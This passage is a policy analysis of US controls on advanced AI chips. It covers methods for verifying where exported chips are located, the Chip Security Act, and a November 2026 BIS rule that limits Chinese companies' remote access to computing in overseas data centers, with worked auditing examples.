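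The collection points should be in the same country as the chips. Sending a chip from Johor to Singapore would mean exporting it from Malaysia. Under the Malaysian trade ministry's broad reading of its 2025 directive, this would require a permit, and some exporters must give notice 30 days ahead. A company could hardly meet a two-day deadline lawfully.

### Inspecting by live video

Video inspections save travel costs, and an auditor can conduct one at short notice. Avellar and Grunewald describe two versions. The operator can install fixed cameras for continuous monitoring, or its staff can carry a camera through the building while an auditor tells them where to go.

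Before a remote walkthrough, the auditor receives the inventory and a map of the racks. During the call, staff show the outside of the building, the server rooms and the rack labels. The auditor then gives them unpredictable instructions, such as to hold up a code, open a particular server or show a random sample of serial numbers. The results go into the same records as those of a physical visit.

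In the Super Micro audit of August 2025, Sun allegedly chose what to film. An auditor directing a live call could have asked him to start a few servers, and the replicas couldn't have started.

AI makes video easier to fake. A company could generate fake live video of a building full of chips. Unexpected requests from the auditor and cameras with a built-in cryptographic certificate, which proves which device recorded the video, make this harder. Fixed cameras can also film each other, so that one records any attempt to cover or move another. But genuine video can still show a fake server, so the auditor also needs proof of identity from the chips themselves.

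The International Atomic Energy Agency uses sealed cameras, which are not commercially available, to watch nuclear material between inspections. Avellar and Grunewald found an ordinary security camera with suitable certificates, but could not confirm that it recorded its location and the time in the way they wanted.

The agency's experience also shows that inspections of declared sites can miss what happens elsewhere. Before 1991, it concentrated on the facilities Iraq had declared and failed to detect a secret weapons program at other sites. Similarly, cameras in Megaspeed's known data centers might have shown every server there working properly without revealing what had happened to the other 50,000 chips.

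### Accredited outside auditors

BIS could have many more people checking chips if it let private firms do some of the work. Under Avellar and Grunewald's plan, BIS would accredit auditors and give them a standard report form. An exporter would have to obtain a report on any customer that bought more than a set number of chips within 12 months. The report would cover the customer's owners, the addresses where it would use the chips, and any red flags and how the exporter had resolved them.

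A BIS computer system would compare these reports with export licenses and shipping records. If a company had bought 2,000 chips and nobody had filed a report on it, the system would notify an officer. Without this check, an exporter could avoid questions by not reporting a customer. BIS staff would then read the reports on the riskiest customers instead of searching through everything by hand.

The same firms could inspect data centers or direct video calls. They would have an advantage over US officials abroad because a Malaysian auditor, for example, knows the local company registers and can enter a building under a contract with its operator. The firms could later check how much computing power a cloud company rents to each customer.

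Auditors depend on clients for payment, and a client can look for a "friendly" auditor, as Chang allegedly did inside Super Micro. BIS could reduce this risk by choosing the auditor itself, charging the exporter or operator a fee, and sending its own officers to repeat some inspections. An auditor that approved a warehouse of replicas would lose its accreditation. Outside auditors do sometimes drop a valuable client, as EY did with Super Micro.

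Avellar and Grunewald discuss costs only in general terms and do not estimate the price of an audit program. BIS would save on inspectors but would need people to test the auditors and build the computer system. BIS cannot yet send its staff reminders about overdue checks, so it would probably need more than a year to do this well.

### Using the methods together

Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking chips' locations continuously by signal delay, occasionally confirming the results by video, and reserving physical visits for high-risk exports or signs of trouble. Suppose a company in Johor has registered 10,000 chips. In one week, 9,720 of them respond to a server in Singapore quickly enough to rule out China. The company has reported another 40 as broken over the past year, close to the expected 45. The other 240 do not respond. The company says they are in storage, but only 100 are,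 and it has sold the other 140 to a broker.

BIS recalls three of the 240 silent chips, chosen at random. The chance that the company no longer has at least one of the three is about 93 percent, compared with about 4 percent if BIS had drawn three from the full list of 10,000. The signal check narrowed the search, although it could not identify which of the silent chips were missing. If a recalled chip does not arrive, BIS can send an officer with the remaining serial numbers.

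Combining methods adds the most protection when they fail for different reasons. A smuggler who had extracted the chips' keys could defeat both the signal check and the identity check, so using both would add less protection than it seems. A recall would still help, because trained staff could examine the chip itself. Likewise, video, recalls and visits would all miss a chip that nobody had entered in the registry.

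None of these location checks would reveal that the company had rented some of its chips to a barred Chinese developer.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some of these methods. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the original version would have required companies such as Nvidia to equip chips with location-verification technology before exporting them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a broader version in March 2026.

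*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the committee's text of the bill, which would require the Commerce Secretary, within a year of enactment, to mandate a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips exported, reexported or transferred abroad. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has diverted the chip, as far as practicable and with techniques feasible at the time. It could use software or hardware in the chip, or be physical.

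Commerce could choose signals from the chip, statements by the company, or on-site audits and inventories, and any one of these would be enough. The law could therefore lead to a worldwide network of landmark servers or to little more than regular paperwork from the buyer, depending largely on what Commerce considered reliable.

Rehman, who notes having no legal background, criticizes the bill for asking only for "periodic" audits. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because an operator that knows when inspectors are coming can move its equipment. The criticism is sound, although the word "periodic" would not stop Commerce from making unannounced visits. Rehman also points out that the May 2025 version had shorter deadlines. The requirement would apply to chips when companies export or transfer them, so it would apparently not cover chips already installed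 abroad until someone moved them.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it along with two other bills, one limiting chip sales to China and one covering chipmaking equipment. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on December 3. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that this was the first time Scott had signaled support for the measures.

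The Chip Security Act's chances look good because Congress has passed a defense policy bill every year for more than half a century. But congressional leaders had not released the final text by December 4, and in 2025 Nvidia successfully lobbied to remove a different chip measure from the defense bill. Faisal summarizes the current version as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests Commerce could still choose between them. If the bill becomes law before the end of the year, Commerce could have until late 2027 to apply it.

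### Objections and replies

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who cosponsored the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when a reporter asked about it, according to Newsroom America.

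Other evidence also suggests that tracking is feasible. Independent experts told Reuters in May 2025 that much of the necessary technology already existed. Alphabet uses something similar to locate its own AI chips across its data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Nvidia has since required foreign cloud companies to use its software, so it evidently thinks the basic method works. The industry's word "untested" is still partly fair, because Alphabet was tracking chips in its own buildings and Nvidia's customers had installed the software willingly, while a smuggler would try to defeat it. No published test shows how well tracking would hold up against such attempts.

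Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that hidden back doors and "kill switches" would give hackers a way to attack important computer systems. This is a serious argument against one of Foster's original ideas, preventing unlicensed chips from starting up, because a mistake or a stolen password could then shut down a hospital's computers. By contrast, a location check only requires the chip to sign a number and send it back, and the landmark server needs no control over the chip. Any new software can still contain flaws, so outside experts should examine it before millions of chips depend on it.

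Customers may also worry about privacy. Scher and Thiergart point out that signal delay can reveal little more than a chip's general location. Nvidia's software, however, also collects information about how the hardware is running, and a bank or a foreign ministry might not want an American company to know when its servers are busiest. Nvidia could address this by separating the location check from the hardware monitoring, so that BIS or an auditor received only the chip's identity and the reply time. Video inspections and recalls would need similar limits, since a camera can record security arrangements and a chip sent to an embassy leaves its owner's control.

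Malaysia and Singapore, which decline to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, may see the same measures as an American claim to police their territory. An order to deliver property to a US embassy within two days would be especially hard to defend in parliament. Washington could instead make recalls a condition that buyers accept in a license or contract, and let local officials receive the chips. It could also share the tracking results with the host government. Malaysia might welcome them because it is considering a law to record how many chips data centers bring in. Signal delay may be the easiest method to accept because it doesn't require US officials to enter a building.

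The industry's remaining fear is that buyers will turn to suppliers that don't track their chips. Three companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, replied in a letter to congressional leaders that better verification would increase sales, because the US government could approve exports faster and open new markets. The companies develop location technology and acknowledged that they would benefit from the bill, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik's summary of NBC's reporting (俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026)).

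The argument is most convincing for countries where a license is the main obstacle. A data center in Johor that now needs one might accept tracking if it meant getting its chips three months sooner. The argument is weaker for buyers that never needed a license, since tracking would only add conditions for them. Commerce could make the exchange explicit by promising faster licensing decisions to operators whose chips respond regularly to tracking checks and whose inventories have passed a random check.

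## The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

A developer in Beijing can use every H100 in a Johor data center while each chip stays in its original rack, has the right serial number and responds promptly to every signal test. The developer sends its program and data over the internet, the chips do the calculations, and the finished AI model comes back as a file. An officer inspecting the racks would see the same machines drawing the same power whoever was renting them. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed is suspected of, among other things, selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

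### How renting stayed outside the rules

BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that a company providing computing capacity over a network was not exporting anything, because the customer received the results of a calculation while the computer stayed where it was. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS similarly did not count a foreigner's use of a program on an American server as an export, as long as the user could not download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology. BIS reaffirmed its view of rented computing in 2014. When it restricted AI chips in 2022, Chinese companies could still rent thousands of the H100s they were unable to buy.

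BIS then restricted some rentals while keeping its 2009 position. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added a red flag for cloud companies in the United States (Faegre Drinker, 2025). It applied when a provider trained an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and then handed over the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

In its May 2025 policy statement, BIS addressed data centers abroad. It warned that a supplier or cloud company could need a license if it knew that chips would be used to train a model for a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country, and that the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning also covered chips a cloud company already had. But a provider renting computing power to a Chinese chatbot company rarely knows of any military purpose, so most rentals could continue.

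In January 2026 BIS set conditions for selling certain chips to China itself. The buyer must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). BIS therefore required some buyers in China to screen their cloud customers ten months before it had a general rule for data centers in Malaysia.

The May 2026 guidance confirmed that a Chinese-owned company still needed a license to buy the chips abroad, even though BIS was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule. This covered ownership of the hardware, but a Malaysian company that rented computing power to a Chinese customer was still mostly outside the controls.

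BIS released the rule in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on November 19. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, the release came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and admitted an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. BIS issued an "interim final" rule, which allowed it to take effect before the public could comment. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. Comments are open until January 19, 2027.

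### What the rule covers

The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. A company now needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, the regulatory measure of computing power. BIS will review applications case by case. Under the 2023 rule, it presumed denial when a Chinese-owned company wanted to buy the chips, so such a company may now have a better chance of renting them than of buying them.

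BIS regulates the rental by requiring a license to deliver or transfer a chip for this use, but it has not declared that renting is an export. Wiley's lawyers therefore describe the 2009 position as narrowed but not overturned.

BIS included a clause on changes of use, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by filling its racks first and finding Chinese customers later. Under the EAR, a "transfer" includes a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country, even if the item stays in place. An operator that bought chips for Malaysian customers in 2025 would therefore need a license to start renting 1,000 H100s to a Shanghai company in 2027. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the operator had no part in the original sale, so buying used servers does not avoid the rule. Building the chips into a foreign-made system does not avoid it either, although the EAR often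 exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts.

The rule can apply to a data center anywhere outside the United States. It should therefore apply in Abu Dhabi, where the license limits on Chinese remote access appear to have lapsed in July. It apparently does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips located in the United States, since nobody exports those chips or transfers them within a foreign country.

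BIS counts "linked data centers" together, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading one customer's chips across several of its linked facilities. Data centers are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they offer to Chinese customers from the rest. That could keep a site's total below the threshold and would make the records easier to audit.

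It is less clear how to count several Chinese customers in one building. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers in one place to computing power supplied to "an entity" and in another to power supplied to "companies". If two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 600 H100s from the same provider, each is under the threshold, but their combined total is well over it. The word "aggregate" favors adding them up, but an operator with ten small Chinese customers would want BIS to confirm this before turning any away.

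### Converting 12,000,000 TPP into chips

At 15,832 TPP per H100, the threshold equals 757.96 chips, so the limit allows at most 757 chips, or 94 full eight-chip servers. Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* gives a similar per-chip figure, equating 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 TPP each.

The number is smaller for newer chips, as this comparison based on Nvidia's published speeds shows.

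| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips that reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | About 2,400 |
| H100, server version (2022) | 15,832 | About 760 |
| B200 (2024) | 36,000 | About 330 |
| GB300 (2025) | 60,000 | About 200 |

The GB300 figure depends on 4-bit numbers, which developers use mainly to run models they have already trained. A customer training a model at 16 bits would get much less computing power from 200 GB300s than from 760 H100s, even though the regulation treats them as equal.

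A larger limitation is that TPP measures speed, so the threshold restricts how much computing power a customer can use at one time but not for how long. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A customer with 757 H100s gets about 18,200 chip-hours a day and could reach that total in roughly five months without its provider needing a license. V3 is well behind the best models of late 2026, and companies also need much computing power for experiments before the final run. Still, the threshold slows Chinese developers more than it stops them, unless they need a model quickly or need a very large one.

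### Exceptions and deadlines

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media company shows next. The agency considers them less dangerous than advanced models. The exemption comes with reporting and due-diligence conditions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

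The exemption is commercially important because China's large internet companies need recommender systems, but it is difficult to police. A company could rent 5,000 H100s to recommend videos and use them at night to train a language model. The provider might notice a change in how the chips exchange data, but some newer recommenders use the same type of neural network as chatbots, so the two workloads can look alike. A provider could ask the customer to keep recommendation work on separate servers and to explain any large change in the workload. It would have to examine the customer's programs to be certain, and few customers would agree to that.

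Data centers that already provided significant computing power to companies from Macau or D:5 countries before the rule was published must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19. An operator that applies in late January therefore needs BIS to decide quickly. Operators that continue without a license "face future export restrictions". BIS seems to have a stronger legal position when an operator begins a new service, because the change of use itself requires a license. For an older service, the stated penalty is losing access to future chips, which would matter much less to an operator that already has all the hardware it wants than to one that plans to expand.

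Applying could also be risky because the rule contains contestable statements about whether earlier rentals were legal. An operator that applies has to describe its Chinese customers to an agency that may believe the operator should not have served them.

The second main part of the rule requires sellers to get a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever the data center's customers are. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in the five countries without a license if the supplier reports the transactions. Stan writes that the reports are monthly.

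The two parts work independently, so the American exclusion does not let an American company rent unlimited computing power to Chinese customers.

| Data center and planned use, from November 19, 2026 | License needed? |
|---|---|
| American cloud company in Johor, no customers from Macau or D:5 countries | No, if the supplier files the reports |
| Malaysian company in Johor, no customers from Macau or D:5 countries | Yes, because of the destination |
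| American cloud company in Johor, renting 2,000 H100s to a Shanghai AI developer | Yes, because of the customer |
| Japanese company in Tokyo, renting 2,000 H100s to the same developer | Yes, because of the customer |
| Japanese company in Tokyo, renting 500 H100s to the same developer and none to similar customers | No |
| Japanese company in Tokyo, renting 2,000 H100s to a Shanghai retailer for product recommendations | No, if the work qualifies for the exemption |

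### Finding out who the customer is

To apply the rule, a cloud company has to know where each customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS expects data centers and exporters to perform "robust due diligence", including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in Macau or the D:5 countries.

A provider would start with the company that signs the contract and trace its owners through company registers. A Singaporean startup may belong to a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, which belongs to another in the Cayman Islands, whose managers work in Hangzhou. The location of the headquarters matters more than the place of registration, which is sensible because several of China's largest technology companies are incorporated in the Cayman Islands. The provider would ask who controls the votes, who pays the bills and who will use the account, then look for evidence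 that contradicts the answers. One warning sign would be that the customer's money comes from China, as it did for Janford Realtor, the Florida company accused of ordering AI chips with fake contracts.

Some cases will be difficult even if everyone is honest. A company founded by Chinese engineers may really have moved its headquarters to Singapore. Another may have several Chinese investors, none with a large enough stake to be its parent. Neither company necessarily meets the rule's test, even though BIS wants providers to investigate who owns them. Providers also have to repeat the check, because a Chinese company can buy a customer during the contract.

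The rule also covers "indirect" access. If a Thai reseller rents 2,000 H100s from a provider and sublets them to a company in Shenzhen, the provider's contract is with a genuine Thai business. The provider therefore needs to ask resellers for their customer lists and reserve the right to check them. A reseller has a good commercial reason to refuse, since the provider could use the list to take the reseller's customers.

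### Measuring what each customer used

Ownership checks show who a customer is. To learn whether that customer is over the threshold, an auditor needs allocation logs, which record which servers were assigned to each account and when. Invoices and bank receipts provide a partial check on the logs, because a provider whose records show it giving away computing power is probably being paid in some other way.

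An auditor can also estimate the amount of work done:

Work = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the customer achieves. It is well below 100 percent even for skilled developers, because chips spend time waiting for data. The legal threshold does not depend on utilization or time, so the auditor uses the peak number of chips to decide whether the provider needed a license. The total amount of work helps the auditor find customers who are missing from the records.

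As an example, take an invented cloud company in Johor that has 4,000 H100s in 500 servers and gives an auditor these records for a 30-day month:

| Customer | H100s rented | Days | Chip-hours | Peak TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian bank | 400 | 30 | 288,000 | 6.3 million |
| Japanese robotics company | 1,200 | 30 | 864,000 | 19.0 million |
| Singaporean AI startup | 600 | 30 | 432,000 | 9.5 million |
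| Thai software company | 480 | 20 | 230,400 | 7.6 million |

The Japanese company rents more than 12 million TPP, but it has no parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The auditor finds that the Singaporean startup's parent is in Hangzhou, but the startup rents 9.5 million TPP, which is under the threshold, so on these records the provider does not need a license for it.

The auditor then notices that the Thai software company pays from the startup's bank account and that the same administrator logs in to both customers' accounts. If the Hangzhou parent controls both accounts, it had the use of 1,080 H100s, or 17.1 million TPP, for 20 days. The provider needed a license if it knew this or was aware of a high probability of it. A provider that had never compared its customers' payment details would claim that it did not know, and BIS would have to show that the provider had ignored warning signs.

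Next, the auditor checks for customers who are not listed at all. The four customers used 1,814,400 of the 2,880,000 chip-hours available, and the provider says that the rest were idle. An H100's peak speed is about 989.5 trillion operations per second, so at 40 percent utilization the listed customers performed about 2.6 × 10^24 operations:

1,814,400 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989.5 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 2.6 × 10^24

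Suppose the servers' own activity counters add up to 3.4 × 10^24 operations. The difference of about 0.8 × 10^24 is what 800 H100s would do in a month at 40 percent utilization, and 800 chips are enough to exceed the threshold. But the provider could answer that its customers achieved 53 percent utilization instead of 40, which would account for all of the work. The auditor therefore needs measurements for each account and can't rely on a typical utilization figure.

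A surprise check would settle the matter faster. When all four customers are active, they occupy 335 servers, so the provider lists the other 165 as idle. If a hidden customer is using 100 of those, an auditor who picks four "idle" servers at random has about a 98 percent chance of finding at least one in use. The auditor could do this by live video or a supervised remote connection. The check has to come without warning because the provider can stop a program in seconds, much faster than a smuggler can refill a warehouse.

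All of these checks depend on logs that the provider controls. If the provider sent a copy of each day's log to an outside party, it could not rewrite the record later, though it could still enter false information at the time. Electricity records can also serve as a cross-check. A hundred busy servers draw about a megawatt, so a large hidden customer should show up in the bill.

### Splitting orders among providers

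A developer that wants 2,400 H100s can rent 600 from each of four unrelated providers. The chips total 38 million TPP, more than three times the threshold, but each provider supplies only 9.5 million, which is below it. None of the providers needs a license, even if all four keep accurate logs and know who their customer is. The clause on linked data centers was written for facilities that operate as a unified whole, and four competitors' facilities normally don't. If the developer connected the four sites over the internet, BIS might argue that they were linked, but it would have to show that the providers knew about the connection.

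Splitting work across distant sites slows the training of a single model, because thousands of chips must constantly exchange intermediate results and the slow connections between sites leave many of them waiting. It causes much less delay for work that divides easily, such as answering users' questions, generating training data or running many small experiments. A Chinese developer could do that work abroad and save its own chips for the final training run.

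Front companies make splitting harder to trace. The developer could use a different company at each provider, each with its own directors and bank account, and even a careful provider could not connect them on its own. BIS could connect them only if providers reported their customers' ultimate owners to it and it compared the lists. The rule's threshold leaves out the customers this comparison would need, because a provider renting 600 H100s to a Chinese company does not have to apply for anything.

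Nvidia might see more than BIS, since its cloud partners must give it some customer information. But Nvidia's 49 percent limit on their Chinese business is much looser than the new rule. For a provider with 4,000 H100s, 49 percent would be 1,960 chips, or about 31 million TPP.

### The argument for the rule

The government argues that renting advanced chips gives a Chinese developer the same computing power as buying them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already required a license to sell these chips to a company headquartered in China, and it calls the new control a "logical extension" of that requirement. Someone can train a model for cyber-espionage or weapons design without physical access to the hardware. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) adds that cloud computing has made it increasingly easy to get around the limits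 on shipments.

The basic argument is convincing, particularly for large training runs. It would be inconsistent to spend years tracing servers through Malaysia while the intended users could rent the same servers there. In a letter of November 12, senators had also urged Commerce to address remote access, smuggling and the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

A cloud provider can record how a customer uses rented chips and close the account at any time, which is not possible once a chip has been smuggled to Shenzhen. If the rule pushes Chinese developers from cloud accounts to smuggled hardware, the US government will see even less of their computing use than it does now. The case-by-case license policy could prevent some of this if BIS approves some rentals in return for detailed logs, but BIS has not said how often it expects to do so.

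### Objections from operators and governments

Data center companies in Southeast Asia object mainly to the cost and the uncertainty. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, quotes a property consultant in Johor who says that investors have become more selective and that projects without a clear way to comply could have trouble raising money. An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian data center project predicts that up to half of the future capacity that companies in the region have under contract "may not happen", but this is one person's guess. The manager also says that operators reserved more electricity than they were sure to need, half of it for Chinese clients, so some of this capacity might never have been built even without the rule.

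Lawyers see the definitions as the more immediate problem. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and how to add up linked sites as key issues for public comments. BIS could resolve most of the definitional problems in guidance or a final rule, but operators with Chinese customers have to act by February 17, four weeks after comments close.

The choice of countries has also drawn criticism. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence of diversion. The Megaspeed and Super Micro allegations are a fairly good reason to single out Southeast Asia, but they don't explain why BIS included Brazil.

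Malaysia has cooperated on some points and held firm on others. After the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List on November 24, Malaysia's trade ministry had operators told not to host them, lease them space or provide them services, Mustaffa reports. The ownership test is much harder to follow than a list of seven names. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that transactions involving customers from outside the United States could require more extensive checks by US authorities, according to AsiaOne.

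On December 1 Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies, but not similar restrictions on companies from China or elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) shows that he was talking mostly about companies that make chips in Malaysia, so his statement doesn't settle whether US officials may examine the accounts of a Malaysian provider's Chinese customers. It does suggest that Malaysia would resist a demand to turn Chinese customers away.

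Beijing called the controls "economic coercion". On November 20, President Trump described a much stricter policy than the one BIS had published. He said the United States was keeping data centers out of other countries because China would otherwise take them all, and he promised "tremendous penalties" without giving details, according to EconoTimes. The published rule allows data centers in other countries, and American companies don't need a license to put chips in the five new ones. An operator planning for 2027 can't be sure which policy it will face.

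### Can BIS enforce it?

BIS has to enforce a rule that it did not write. In its announcement, it credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The rule may still be workable, but BIS's licensing staff and export control officers are the people who know how long an application or a site visit takes.

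BIS will have to decide license applications for five more countries, one of which has 117 approved data center projects, and judge whether operators around the world have counted their Chinese customers correctly. In July it had only 25 enforcement officials abroad. An officer who can identify an H100 may never have read a cloud company's allocation logs. BIS would need some people who have run cloud systems, but cloud companies can pay them far more.

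The reports BIS will receive cover only part of the problem. Suppliers file them for American companies in the five countries, but seldom know who rents a chip after delivery. License conditions could require other operators to report on their customers, much as the Data Center VEU program did, but only if those operators apply for a license.

BIS will get its first useful evidence when the 90 days end. Some of the Malaysian capacity that serves the Chinese market has no advanced AI chips, some runs recommender systems, and some is rented to customers under the threshold. BIS should still expect either a fair number of applications from Malaysia by February 17 or evidence that providers have closed large accounts. If it sees neither, it will have good reason to ask for logs.
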